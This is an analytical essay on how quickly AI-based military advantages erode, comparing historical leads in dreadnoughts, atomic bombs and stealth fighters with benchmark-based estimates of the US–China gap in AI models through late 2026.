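# How quickly AI-based military advantages erode through diffusion and imitation

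## What it means for a military lead to erode

A military lead is a capability that one side has and its rival still lacks. Leads rarely last, because capabilities spread when researchers publish, manufacturers sell, spies steal, or engineers in another country work out the same thing independently. Military scholars call the spread of a capability, by any route, diffusion. Its speed matters a great deal to the United States now, because American companies build the most capable AI models and the Pentagon wants to turn their lead into an advantage over China and Russia. Defence planners use the word offset for a technology that a country adopts to cancel a rival's advantage in numbers or position, and American officials have discussed AI in those terms since the 2010s. An offset that rivals can copy within a year may still be worth having, but it is much less valuable than one that lasts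 twenty years.

Kyle Dotterrer, an American army captain and research scientist, doubts that a lead in AI can last as earlier ones did. Dotterrer's *You Can't Stockpile AI*, which the Modern War Institute at West Point published in March 2026, compares AI with the atomic bomb. The physics of nuclear fission has been in textbooks for generations, yet very few states have built a bomb, because enriched uranium and precision manufacturing equipment are scarce and governments can deny them to others. Ideas in AI spread even more easily, through open publication, researchers who change countries and models that anyone can download, and the necessary chips are commercial goods. Dotterrer calls this "idea fluidity" and concludes that rivals can now replicate a breakthrough in months or even weeks, when it once took years or decades.

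A frontier model is one of the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given date. An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters, the numbers that determine its behaviour, anyone can download, run and modify. Compute is the processing power needed to train and run AI models. Dotterrer's position is less stark than the title suggests. Knowledge of how to build AI models may be freely available, but each armed force still needs its own compute and engineers who can fit a general model to a military problem, and published research supplies neither. On this view, an advantage survives for whoever moves fastest from an available capability to a working one.

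The claim about ideas seems broadly right but somewhat overstated. A count of published papers measures how much researchers share, but not whether they share their most valuable methods, and the leading American developers keep their best models' parameters to themselves. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) describes competitors identifying a leading laboratory's advances and reverse-engineering them, which would be unnecessary if the laboratory had published everything. Laboratories therefore do have secrets, but they don't keep them for long. Dotterrer also puts open-weight models just three months behind the best, and other measurements give lags that are longer but still a matter of months.

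Eight years earlier, Michael Horowitz, a political scientist who studies how military innovations spread, had left the question open. His *Artificial Intelligence, International Competition, and the Balance of Power* (2018) treats AI as an enabling technology, more like electricity or the combustion engine than a missile, and describes two possibilities. In the first, the AI that matters to armed forces closely resembles commercial AI, so companies in many countries have a profit motive to copy it and the first mover gains little. Railways, for example, moved armies in the nineteenth century, but merchants wanted them too, so dense networks were built around the world and no country could keep an advantage in them for long.

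The other possibility is that the most important military uses have no civilian counterpart. An algorithm that coordinates a whole battle at machine speed has no obvious commercial equivalent. Image recognition does have one, but it still needs hardening against jamming and deception before soldiers can rely on it. If such systems also depend on classified information, or on more compute than most countries can afford, few rivals will be able to copy them and the first mover will gain a great deal.

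Horowitz also offers an early version of the claim that software advantages fade faster than hardware ones. He writes that hardware-based capabilities often spread more slowly, especially when each unit is expensive, as an aircraft carrier is. An MQ-9 Reaper drone flown by an algorithm would look the same from the outside as one flown by a remote pilot, and only the software would differ. But training an advanced algorithm takes a great deal of hardware, while running it takes much less. A country that cannot produce a model might therefore still be able to use a copy. In a separate essay, *AI and the Diffusion of Global Power*, Horowitz leans towards expecting AI's general-purpose character to limit first-mover advantages in most areas.

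A military lead in AI could erode in one layer of a system and last in another. Elbaum (2026), in *The Pentagon's AI Edge Is Being Distilled Away*, describes the American military's most advanced systems as dependent on commercial frontier models, and calls access to those models necessary for an edge but not sufficient. The armed forces still have to integrate, test and deploy them. The general model may therefore spread as railways did, while the military application built around it stays hard to copy. How much of the lead survives would depend on how much of the system's performance comes from each layer. As general models improve, they may account for a larger share of that performance, and they are the layer that spreads.

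### Three ways a lead ends

A rival can end a lead by imitation, which means deliberately copying a capability it has seen or obtained. Horowitz distinguishes theft, as when Soviet spies obtained the secrets of the atomic bomb, from mimicry of principles that an observer can work out. AI adds a further method called distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger, model. This lets the developer imitate a system without seeing its parameters.

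Andrea and Mauro Gilli argue in *Why China has not Caught up yet* (2018) that weapons have become so complex that copying the performance of the best ones is harder than it used to be, despite globalisation and better communications. Their argument may not carry over to AI models. A trained model is complex too, but someone who downloads or steals its parameters has a complete working copy, while someone who steals the drawings of a fighter aircraft still has to build the aircraft. The argument applies better to the sensors, networks and trained crews around the model.

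A rival may also develop the same capability through its own research, perhaps knowing only that it is possible. Epoch AI's *Keeping Up with the GPTs* lists three ways in which developers with little compute can compete with richer ones: they can find better algorithms and data on their own, replicate the leaders' innovations, or train on the leaders' outputs. Only the first gives them a chance of overtaking the leaders, while the other two mainly help them catch up. A leader can therefore expect something near parity with a good imitator but may fall behind a good inventor.

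The remaining way a lead can erode is through a countermeasure, a device or tactic that makes a capability useless without copying it. Horowitz's dissertation on innovations in warfare, *The diffusion of military power*, lists countering an innovation as a choice separate from adopting it. *Constraint Breeds Lethality* (Ruzic, 2026) reports that Russian engineers can go from observing a radar emission or heat signature to fielding a modification against it in weeks. Imitation gives both sides the capability, which may change the character of the fighting. Machine guns helped attackers when one side had them, but helped produce the trench stalemate of the First World War when both did. After a successful countermeasure, neither side gets much from the original invention, even if the leader remains well ahead on every technical test.

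How a leading state can protect its advantage depends on how rivals are eroding it. Secrecy and limits on access slow imitation but do little to stop a rival with good laboratories from developing the technology itself. Restricting a rival's compute hampers its research and any copying that requires large training runs. Neither approach stops an enemy that faces a weapon in combat from looking for a way to jam it.

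### The life of a capability and the life of the gap

An AI lead can mean sole possession of a particular capability or a general position ahead of rivals, and much of the disagreement about how long AI leads last comes from confusing the two. Suppose the leader releases a better model every three months and the follower matches each one seven months after its release. The follower eventually matches every model, but after the first three months the leader always has two or three that the follower cannot yet equal. This can continue for as long as both keep the same pace.

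The record so far looks more like this than like a lasting monopoly or a closed race. Epoch AI compared American and Chinese models and found that an American model was at the frontier throughout 2023 to the end of 2025, with Chinese models seven months behind on average. Cloutier and colleagues describe the gap between closed and open-weight models as a cycle in which one laboratory leaps ahead, others catch up, and another leap follows.

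Analysts measure the gap between a leader and a follower in two ways. The backward-looking gap is how long ago the leader had the capability that the follower has now. The forward-looking gap is how long the follower will need to reach the leader's current capability. *How far behind are open models?* illustrates the difference with two reasoning models. OpenAI released o1-preview on 12 September 2024, and 4.3 months later, on 20 January 2025, the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, an open-weight model that reached several of the same test scores. Analysts could measure this interval in January, but in September it was still a forward-looking gap that they would have had to forecast.

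Backward-looking and forward-looking estimates of a lead can differ on the same day. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) put the best Chinese model of July 2026 about five months behind on the backward-looking measure, but estimated that the fastest Chinese developers would need eight or nine months from the release of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview to match it. Published figures are usually backward-looking because those require less guesswork. A military planner who wants to know how long today's advantage will last needs the forward-looking estimate.

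Whether the life of a single capability or the life of the overall lead matters also depends on the task. If a model only has to recognise a vehicle in drone video, the life of the single capability matters, because further improvement by the leader may add little once both sides can do this reliably. In a contest between attackers and defenders of computer networks, each side's success depends on the other's skill, so a lead of several months could continue to matter however capable both sides become.

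### The usable window

Once a country has a capability in the laboratory or can buy access to it, its armed forces still have to put it to use. Fielding time is the period from when a capability becomes available to when armed forces use it routinely. It includes testing, procurement, training and changes to the way units fight. The usable window is the period in which one side has fielded a capability and its rival has not.

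The arithmetic is short. Count time from the day the capability becomes available to the leader. The leader has it in the field once its own fielding time has passed. The rival must first obtain the capability and then field it, so its date is its lag plus its fielding time. The window is the difference between the two dates:

usable window = rival's lag in obtaining the capability + rival's fielding time − own fielding time

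Two invented examples show how much fielding times matter. Suppose the rival obtains the capability seven months after the leader, and both sides take 12 months to field it. The fielding times cancel and the window is seven months. If the leader instead takes 18 months and the rival six, the window is 7 + 6 − 18 = −5 months, so the rival fields the capability five months before the leader. If the same numbers hold for every new model, the leader will always field the capability five months after the rival, despite obtaining it seven months earlier.

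The Royal Navy invented the aircraft carrier in 1918 but, as Horowitz recounts, thought of its aircraft mainly as spotters for battleships. The American and Japanese navies, which had less invested in the battleship, gained the capability that mattered by turning the carrier into a mobile airfield.

Fielding a system a month sooner lengthens the leader's window as much as delaying the rival by another month. But a countermeasure can shorten the window without changing any term in the formula. If an enemy learns to jam a new system two months after first encountering it, the window lasts two months instead of the calculated seven.

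Estimates of American fielding time vary widely, partly because people mean different things by fielding. Dotterrer cites a Pentagon directive to integrate commercial models within thirty days of their public release. Ruzic says a Western defence programme typically takes five to ten years from concept to deployment, while the makers of Russia's Lancet attack drone respond within weeks to problems that operators report. This comparison is a little unfair because it sets whole new programmes beside changes to a weapon already in production. The thirty-day figure is also misleading if it means only that a model is running on a military network. Steckler (2026), in *Confronting the Barriers to AI Diffusion in the U.S. Military*, expects software-only tools to be simpler to build and scale than autonomous drones, but still to face institutional inertia and integration problems. Richard Danzig,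 a former Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026), for *AI and International Security*, that AI is like a feast set before someone whose jaw is wired shut. With a lag of seven months, an advantage seems realistic where a new model can be added to a system that units already use. Where the advantage requires new equipment or a new way of fighting, seven months will probably be too short unless the rival is just as slow.

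The length of the window matters for deterrence, which means discouraging an attack by convincing a rival that it would fail or bring unacceptable retaliation. Deterrence is stable when neither side expects to gain by attacking, now or later, and a temporary lead gives both sides a reason to think about timing. Neither side can be sure when the lead will end. A government can roughly determine its own fielding time, but it has to estimate its rival's, and it may not know what the rival has already obtained, since Chinese developers also run unreleased models. Horowitz argued in 2018 that progress in AI is much harder to observe than the building of an aircraft carrier, and that governments tend to assume the worst when they cannot see a rival's progress.

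## How long hardware leads lasted: the dreadnought, the atomic bomb and the stealth fighter

Historians can date the end of older leads in military hardware quite precisely, which nobody can yet do for the American lead in AI. HMS Dreadnought, a British battleship of 1906, had the firepower of two or three earlier battleships and made all earlier ones obsolete, including Britain's own. The F-22 Raptor is an American stealth fighter, whose shape and surface greatly reduce the distance at which radar can detect it. The table shows how long the leads in dreadnoughts, atomic bombs and stealth fighters lasted, measured from the leader's first working example to its main rival's.

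| Capability | Leader's first | Rival's first | Lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-big-gun battleship | HMS Dreadnought, December 1906 | SMS Nassau, October 1909 | 2 years 10 months |
| Atomic bomb | American test, July 1945 | Soviet test, August 1949 | 4 years 1 month |
| Stealth fighter | F-22, December 2005 | J-20, late 2016 or autumn 2017 | 11 to 12 years |

The ships' dates are when they entered service, and the F-22's is the month it reached initial operational capability, according to the U.S. Air Force Academy's *The Contrails*. Sources differ by about a year on when China's J-20 entered service. Newdick (2026), in *How Many J-20 Mighty Dragon Fighters Does China Actually Have?*, gives late 2016, while *Why China has not Caught up yet* gives autumn 2017. Counting from the F-117, an older U.S. stealth aircraft, would give a longer lead.

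Germany, the Soviet Union and China each set out to build the weapon itself rather than just a countermeasure, such as Russia's jamming of GPS-guided shells in Ukraine. The table ends each lead when the rival produced its first example, but all three leads lasted longer if measured by when the rival matched the leader's quality or numbers.

### Germany's quick copy of the dreadnought

To build a dreadnought, Germany needed a design, heavy guns, steam turbines, instruments for aiming at long range, and shipyards that could fit all of this into one hull. Spying contributed little. As Andrea and Mauro Gilli recount, the Germans had known of the all-big-gun idea since 1903, but their yards kept designing obsolete ships until late 1905. Alfred von Tirpitz, the admiral in charge of the navy, opposed more capable battleships because their cost might break up the political coalition that paid for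 his fleet, and he even obstructed German research on turbines. Britain's lead therefore lasted partly because of German decisions. Once the navy changed its mind, it laid down the Nassau in July 1907 and commissioned it 26 months later.

Germany could move this fast because its industry already made much of what a dreadnought needed. Six-inch armour plate from the Krupp steelworks gave about as much protection as eight-inch British plate, and the country's strong chemical industry developed better propellant for the guns.

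The Nassau was still the weaker ship. It had piston engines where the Dreadnought had turbines, and 11-inch guns instead of 12-inch. The first German battleships with both turbines and 12-inch guns, the Kaiser class, entered service in 1912, more than five years after the Dreadnought. Britain also kept its lead in numbers. The Royal Navy had commissioned three more dreadnoughts in 1909 before the Nassau appeared. At the battle of Jutland in 1916, the two fleets shot about equally well, with 2.45 percent of British shells and 2.3 percent of German ones hitting their targets, but Britain had 28 dreadnought battleships and Germany had 16.

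### A stolen bomb design

Soviet spies obtained far more than German spies had. Klaus Fuchs, a physicist at the American weapons laboratory in Los Alamos, and another spy, David Greenglass, passed on detailed descriptions of how to produce plutonium and of Fat Man, the plutonium bomb that destroyed Nagasaki. Soviet leaders gave priority to copying Fat Man, and the bomb they tested in August 1949 roughly followed its design.

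The spies could not supply plutonium, which a country has to make by irradiating uranium in a reactor and then chemically separating out the plutonium. The Manhattan Project, the American bomb programme, had cornered the world uranium market, so the Soviet Union turned to mines in East Germany and Tajikistan. Soviet industry also struggled to make graphite and uranium metal pure enough for a reactor. An experimental reactor started up in late 1946 and the first production reactor in mid-1948. Chemists separated the first plutonium metal only in mid-1949, shortly before the test.

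This order of events suggests that the design was ready well before the material, and that producing the material determined how long the bomb took. The stolen design did not make the bomb quick to copy. The Soviet Union had begun a small project in 1942 and expanded it enormously after Hiroshima, and it then needed four more years, while the Manhattan Project had needed about three. The comparison is slightly unfair because the Soviet Union was also recovering from a ruinous war, but without espionage it would presumably have taken even longer.

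After its first successful test, the Soviet Union was also still far from having an arsenal. Its next test came in September 1951, more than two years later. The United States had detected fallout from the 1949 explosion, and by the time of the second test it was working on thermonuclear weapons.

In the 1950s the United States relied on nuclear weapons to make up for the Soviet bloc's larger armies, an approach American planners now call the first offset strategy. It worked less well as Soviet nuclear forces approached parity around 1970. The second offset, from the 1970s, combined precision weapons with better sensors and stealth aircraft. The third, which the Pentagon announced in 2014, looked to AI and autonomous systems. CNAS (2019), a Washington think tank, credits American technology with more than two decades of superiority over regional adversaries after the Cold War. It adds that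 the Soviets never matched that technology but that China might. This is consistent with the Soviet bomb, since a country can match one weapon and remain behind in most others.

### Why the stealth fighter took longer

China took about four times as long to field its first stealth fighter as Imperial Germany took to field its first dreadnought, even though China had far better access to foreign technology. The Gillis attribute this to the growing complexity of weapons. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Each component can interfere with many others, so the number of possible faults grows much faster than the number of parts.

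They argue that imitation saves time only under two conditions. The imitator must have the laboratories, test facilities and experienced staff to use what it learns (economists call this absorptive capacity), and the leader's knowledge must be able to reach it. Both conditions held reasonably well in the early twentieth century. Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of entering the business, and car makers could switch to aircraft or tanks with the machines they already had. A modern stealth aircraft requires much greater precision. Three screw heads standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can spoil its low visibility to radar, and civilian factories have little reason to work to that standard.

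The knowledge is hard to transfer because much of it is tacit, so people acquire it through experience and cannot fully write it down. An engineer with thirty years in manufacturing may see at once that one design will be easier to build than another but be unable to explain why. The knowledge is also spread across large organisations. More than 6,000 engineers worked on the F-35, a later American stealth fighter, so a defector could take only a fraction of it abroad. Even the country that developed the knowledge can lose it. The United States needed ten years and more than $90 million to reproduce Fogbank, a material used in its nuclear warheads, because it had kept few records and most of the experienced staff had left.

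Chinese espionage is a good test of the argument. In 2007, 2009 and 2011, Chinese hackers took about fifty terabytes of data from Pentagon servers, including designs of American stealth fighters. China also recruited former employees of Western aerospace organisations, obtained an F-117 that had crashed in Serbia in 1999, and built Russian Su-27 fighters under licence with Russian instructors.

The J-20 nevertheless entered service with features that made it easier to detect than the F-22, and without the engines its designers intended. China spent about $22 billion on engines for its combat aircraft between 2010 and 2015, and one of the J-20's intended engines exploded in a ground test in 2015. When China broke off the Su-27 licence to make its own version of the aircraft, the Chinese engines at one point reportedly needed an overhaul every thirty flying hours, compared with every four hundred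 for the Russian original, even though Chinese engineers had drawings and a working example to work from.

The dates can also be read to mean that the American lead lasted about as long as the American head start. The F-22 took about twenty years from the start of the programme to operational service in 2005, and China, which began work in the late 1990s, also took about twenty years. Copying saved China little or no time, as the Gillis would predict, but China did not fall further behind, and a rival that began earlier might have had a much shorter lag. Copying did save some money. By the Gillis' figures, a J-20 cost $100–120 million and an F-22 about $143 million, a saving of 16 to 30 percent, although their article gives 14 to 20 percent.

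Two cases cannot establish a general law, and China's aviation industry began with little experience beyond old Soviet designs. Japan is a useful check because it was rich, technically advanced and had American help. Its F-2 fighter of the 1990s was still no better than the American F-16 it was based on, and cost at least twice as much. A 2017 study for the US Air Force estimated that even restarting F-22 production would cost $10 billion. Some of that money would presumably have paid for tooling and suppliers, so the estimate is weaker evidence of lost skill than Fogbank.

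Not everyone accepted the argument, which Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019) debated in *Correspondence*, in the same journal as the original article. The Gillis had criticised earlier work by Horowitz, among others. He had warned that closer ties between military and commercial technology could make weapons "lootable", allowing armed forces to quickly reverse-engineer each other's systems.

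### What China has built since

The Gillis described the J-20 as it stood in 2018, and China has built many more since. According to *The Evolution of Russian and Chinese Air Power Threats*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, China had about 50 J-20s in 2020 and was building about 20 a year. By mid-2025 it had about 300 in service, and by the end of that year it was reportedly building about 120 a year. RUSI expects around 1,000 by 2030.

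China's J-20 fleet probably became larger than the American F-22 fleet in 2023 or 2024, about 18 years after the F-22 entered service. This happened in large part because the Pentagon capped F-22 production, which ended at 195 aircraft, including eight for testing (Lockheed Martin 2012). Newdick counts 185 remaining, of which 143 are assigned to combat. The United States has since put its money into the F-35, so having more J-20s than F-22s does not make China's air force equal to the American one.

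Estimates of China's current J-20 fleet are rough. Andreas Rupprecht, a specialist in Chinese military aviation, told Newdick that China had probably received around 500 aircraft by mid-2026. But he had spotted what seemed to be the 300th airframe only the previous autumn, and at 120 aircraft a year, China would have built only about 100 more by mid-2026. Either that airframe was already some months old when he spotted it, production has risen well above 120 a year, or 500 is too high.

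Quality is harder to judge from outside. RUSI describes the J-20s of 2020 as relatively immature and the current version as technologically mature. Newdick reports that a Chinese engine has replaced the Russian ones on production aircraft. The Gillis had cited experts who saw poor near-term prospects for narrowing the engine gap. That now looks too pessimistic, although the mass-produced Chinese engine may still fall short of the F-22's.

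China has done even better with missiles. RUSI credits it with at least two air-to-air missiles in service, the PL-15 and PL-17, that outrange their American and European equivalents. In May 2025 Pakistani fighters using an export version of the PL-15 shot down at least one of India's French-built Rafales. This seems consistent with the Gillis' argument, even though modern missiles are complex, because long experience seems to have mattered here too, and China had it. China had given missiles much more attention than military aviation during the Cold War, and *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology*, published in 2014 by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress, already named missiles as an exception to China's weakness in applied research.

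The complexity argument therefore explains why a rival is slow to produce its first good example, but it is a poor guide to how fast the rival moves after that. Once Chinese factories had learned to build the J-20, annual production rose sixfold in about five years. Tacit knowledge protects a leader until the rival acquires it, then helps the rival build its next aircraft. China has been flying prototypes of two more advanced fighters since late 2024.

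### Which barriers an AI model shares

Epoch AI found that Chinese models trailed American ones by seven months on average. Even the shortest of these hardware leads, the dreadnought's 34 months, was nearly five times as long. This supports the claim that software leads fade faster, but the comparison makes hardware leads look somewhat more durable than they were. The Nassau took 26 months to build, so Germany could not have caught up in seven months even if Britain had handed over the plans. The contrast also shrinks or even reverses if leads are measured in product generations instead of months. The J-20 entered service before the United States had fielded a successor to the F-22, whereas a seven-month lag in AI can mean being two or three models behind.

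Software does not always spread easily either, and the Gillis consider it one of the hardest parts of a fighter to imitate. The F-22 has 1.7 million lines of code, while the F-4 Phantom of 1958 had about a thousand. The F-117 had such an awkward shape that it could not taxi straight without its flight-control software, which drew on more than twenty years of work. Such code is hard to copy because engineers write it for one airframe, so China's J-20 could not fly on software stolen from an F-22. A language model, by contrast, is a file that will run on any suitable server. How easily a capability spreads therefore seems to depend more on how closely its software is tied to particular hardware than on whether the capability counts as hardware or software.

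Compute is the closest equivalent in AI to scarce uranium, so limits on chips might prolong a lead. But a stolen model already works, whereas the Soviet Union still had to produce plutonium for each bomb after Fuchs passed it the design. A country that stole a model would still need compute to run many copies at once, so it could match the best model and remain well behind in how much work its models do.

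Tacit skill is harder to assess. AI developers surely know things about preparing data and rescuing failed training runs that they have never written down. But Chinese developers could hardly have stayed within months of the leaders if this knowledge were as hard to acquire as that needed to build a jet engine. Perhaps there is less of it, or it spreads more easily because smaller groups of people hold it and change employers. The Gillis expected that fitting AI into weapons would require heavy investment across many disciplines and much trial and error, and they thought greater autonomy would make weapons harder to imitate. They also doubted that AI could replace the judgement of experienced engineers. That view predates today's models, and if AI can now do much of those engineers' work, fighters and engines may also become easier to copy.

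Secrecy protected the designs poorly in all three cases. German shipbuilders knew the idea behind the Dreadnought before Britain had built the ship, Soviet physicists had a detailed description of Fat Man, and Chinese engineers had terabytes of American data. They were delayed mostly by things they could not steal, such as plutonium or the skill to make a durable engine. The Gillis quote Ashton Carter, a former US defence secretary, and his co-authors: "what cannot be written down can hardly be stolen." With a trained model, everything is already in the file, so keeping that file secret matters more to a lead in AI than keeping designs secret did to a lead in battleships or fighters.

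## The gap between American and Chinese AI models

The seven-month lag that Epoch AI found between Chinese and American models is a difference in test scores converted into time. Testers give many models the same sets of tasks, known as benchmarks, and combine the results into one score for each model. They then use the models' release dates to calculate the backward-looking gap. Both steps leave room for disagreement. One analyst calculated gaps ranging from six weeks to six months for a single Chinese model released in July 2026.

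### From test scores to months

A plain average of benchmark results is a poor measure of ability, because some benchmarks are much harder than others and few models take all of them. Psychologists met the same problem with exams and developed item response theory, which estimates a student's ability and each question's difficulty together. The Epoch Capabilities Index uses this approach to put models on a single scale. As scaling01 explains, it gives each model one ability and each benchmark a difficulty and a slope:

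chance of success = 1 / (1 + exp(−a(θ − b)))

Here θ is the model's ability, b is the benchmark's difficulty, a is its slope and exp is the exponential function. When ability equals difficulty, the chance of success is one half, so a benchmark's difficulty is the ability a model needs to score 50 percent. The slope determines how quickly the chance rises as ability increases. Epoch fits all the abilities, difficulties and slopes at once, choosing the values that best reproduce the models' actual scores.

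Epoch AI puts China's DeepSeek-V3.2 at 144.6 and OpenAI's GPT-5.2 at 152.0, both from December 2025. On a hypothetical benchmark with an invented difficulty of 144.6 and slope of 0.2, DeepSeek-V3.2 would score 50 percent. For GPT-5.2, a(θ − b) is 0.2 × 7.4 = 1.48, which gives 81 percent. If the slope were 0.05, GPT-5.2 would score 59 percent. Anyone who looked only at this second benchmark would think the models nearly equal, although the gap in ability is 7.4 points in both cases.

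OpenAI's o4-mini had reached an ability score of 144.9 in April 2025, so DeepSeek-V3.2 was about seven and a half months behind. This estimate is imprecise because the confidence range for DeepSeek-V3.2 runs from 141.0 to 147.2. At the top of that range, it would have been roughly level with Grok 4, an American model less than five months older, and at the bottom, level with o3-mini, which was ten months older.

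CAISI (2026), the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses a simpler version of the model in which every task has the same slope. It reports results in terms of odds, the chance of success divided by the chance of failure. On its scale, an advantage of D points multiplies the odds of solving any given task by 10^(D/400), so a 400-point advantage means ten times the odds.

In CAISI's April 2026 evaluation, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 800 and GPT-5.5 scored 1260. The 460-point difference means that GPT-5.5's odds of solving a given task are about 14 times those of DeepSeek V4 Pro. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 50 percent chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 has a 93 percent chance. If DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 10 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 60 percent chance. The gap is smaller on easy tasks. When DeepSeek V4 Pro has a 90 percent chance, GPT-5.5 has about a 99 percent chance.

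Easy tests hide most of the gap between models. On competition mathematics from 2025, DeepSeek V4 Pro scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. On PortBench, an unpublished CAISI test in which models rewrite a program in another programming language, DeepSeek scored 44 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 78.

### Estimates from 2023 to July 2026

Epoch's average of seven months covers gaps ranging from four to 14 months. Most estimates for individual Chinese models in 2026 fall towards the lower end of that range.

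| Chinese model | American level it matched | Backward-looking gap | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leading models, 2023–2025 | Successive American leaders | 7 months on average (4 to 14) | Epoch AI |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro, April 2026 | GPT-5, August 2025 | About 8 months | CAISI |
| GLM-5.2, June 2026 | GPT-5.2, December 2025 | About 6 months | CAISI |
| Kimi K3, July 2026 | GPT-5.3-Codex, February 2026 | About 5 months | scaling01, using Epoch's method |

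DeepSeek's own results suggested a much smaller gap, putting V4 Pro about level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then two months old. CAISI got similar results to DeepSeek on one of the benchmarks DeepSeek had reported, so CAISI had probably set the model up correctly. The disagreement came mostly from the choice of tests. V4 Pro did worse on benchmarks that DeepSeek had left out, including PortBench and a partly private test of abstract reasoning, on which it scored 46 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 79 percent. CAISI had committed to its list of benchmarks before seeing the results, which is a good reason to prefer its figure.

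Z.ai, a Beijing company, likewise said its GLM-5.2 model was between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8 at coding. But in CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), the model scored 42 percent on PortBench, slightly below DeepSeek V4 Pro and well below Opus 4.8, which scored 61 percent. CAISI judged GLM-5.2 similar overall to GPT-5.2, which was six months older.

Some of the fall from eight months to six may have come from a change in CAISI's tests rather than from China catching up. The July assessment does not list the abstract-reasoning benchmark on which DeepSeek V4 Pro had done so badly.

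A much stronger claim came a week later, after the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced Kimi K3, an open-weight model with 2.8 trillion parameters, on 16 July. Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* declared that "America's commanding lead in advanced AI is gone", and analysts quoted in Shen's *Why China's open-weight AI model Kimi K3 is sparking anxiety* (2026) thought K3 could narrow the gap to weeks. They had some evidence from Artificial Analysis, a company that tests and compares AI models. Its *Four frontier launches in eight days* (2026) ranked K3 third in the world on its Intelligence Index, which averages scores from several benchmarks. K3 scored 57 points, only three behind the leader.

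The analyst scaling01 calculated that this score put K3 only about a month and a half behind the American frontier. The analyst then estimated K3's position on Epoch's scale at 155.5, using the first independent test results and Moonshot's own. American models had passed that level between early February and early March, so K3 was 4.4 to 5.3 months behind. Fitting trend lines to the best models from each country gave a gap of six months.

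The longer estimates seem closer to the truth for general ability. K3 was strongest on short coding problems and on agent tasks, in which a model takes many steps with software tools. Together these made up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01's count. K3 did much worse on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, where it trailed a seven-month-old version of GPT-5.2. It was also far behind at hacking, scoring 32.2 percent in a US and British government test on which the top American models averaged 76.2 percent (Shen, 2026, *China's Kimi K3 well behind US rivals in cyberattack ability, study shows*).

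In Moonshot's own comparison, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks but beat Claude Fable 5, the best public American model at the time, on only 12. Axios was right that K3 had caught up at some commercially important kinds of programming, but the claim that it had erased the whole American lead was wrong.

### Why catching up takes longer than the gap suggests

K3 also shows how a backward-looking gap of five months can go with a forward-looking gap of seven to 12. The calculation needs four dates:

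- In early February 2026, GPT-5.3-Codex brought American models to about the level K3 would reach, 155.5.
- On 7 April, Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which scaling01 puts at 161.
- On 16 July, K3 reached 155.5.
- Around 23 December, Moonshot would reach 161 if it kept improving at its past rate.

The backward-looking gap runs from February to July, which is 5.3 months. The forward-looking gap for Mythos Preview runs from April to December, which is 8.6 months. The second gap is longer because the American frontier rose by 5.5 points in two months, while Moonshot, which has been improving by about 14 points a year, would need more than five months to do the same:

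forward-looking gap = backward-looking gap + follower's time to climb − leader's time to climb

8.6 = 5.3 + 5.3 − 2.0

If both sides took the same time to complete each step, the last two terms would cancel and the two gaps would be equal. A backward-looking figure does not reflect a sudden jump by the leader until the follower has matched it.

The forecast of 8.6 months is quite uncertain. The likely range was 7 to 10.5 months for Moonshot and 6.6 to 12.5 months for Z.ai, which had been improving faster from a lower level. A trend through all the leading Chinese models gave 11 months. The target score was also uncertain, because scaling01 had to convert Anthropic's internal score for Mythos Preview to Epoch's scale, and plausible results ranged from 158 to 166.

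The formula for the usable window counts from April, so the full 8.6 months applies, even though more than three of those months had passed by mid-July and only about five remained. Using the five-month backward-looking gap instead would have made the window seem more than three months too short.

Moonshot released its next model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, on 23 October, two months before the forecast date. Some evidence suggests that its ability was also ahead of the forecast. *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026), from Britain's AI Security Institute, found it about equal at hacking to a model that Anthropic had released in June. K3.1 Pro did less well on general tests, however.

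### New tests and new models in late 2026

By early December 2026, no Chinese model was in the top ten of the Artificial Analysis index. *美国大模型为何再度领先？* ("Why are American AI models ahead again?"; 祁, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led with 65, followed by GPT-6.2 Astra and Gemini 4 Neon with 62. The best Chinese model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, was twelfth with 47, 18 points behind the leader. In July, K3 had been three points behind.

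Half of that gap appeared when Artificial Analysis changed its tests. Artificial Analysis' *Kimi K3.1 Pro* gives the model 55 points on the old version of the index, which put it fourth. The same model scored 46 on version 5, which Artificial Analysis (2026) introduced on 27 October.

| Date | Leading American model | Leading Chinese model | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | GPT-5.5: 60 | Kimi K2.6: 54 | 6 |
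| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5: 60 | Kimi K3: 57 | 3 |
| October 2026, old tests | 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 55 | 3 |
| October 2026, new tests | Claude Opus 5.5: 58 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 46 | 12 |
| December 2026, new tests | Claude Fable 5.2: 65 | Kimi K3.1 Pro: 47 | 18 |

The April scores come from Artificial Analysis' *Recent open weights model launches* (2026). The company changed its tests between April and July and again before October, so even the narrowing from six points to three may not be real. Raschka (2026) also warns against comparing scores across versions. American models can lose points this way too, as GPT-5.6 Sol did when it fell from 59 points in July to 47 on the version introduced in September.

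Only the last two rows of the table use essentially the same tests. Between them the American lead grew by six points, because Anthropic, OpenAI and Google released better models and Moonshot did not. The increase is real, but it came in the six weeks after a Chinese release, when the American lead would be expected to grow for a while anyway. If the next Chinese flagship scores in the mid-60s within a few months, the increase will look like part of the usual cycle. If the model arrives late or scores well below that, the lead has grown beyond the usual cycle, perhaps because of tighter limits on chips or AI's growing role in American research.

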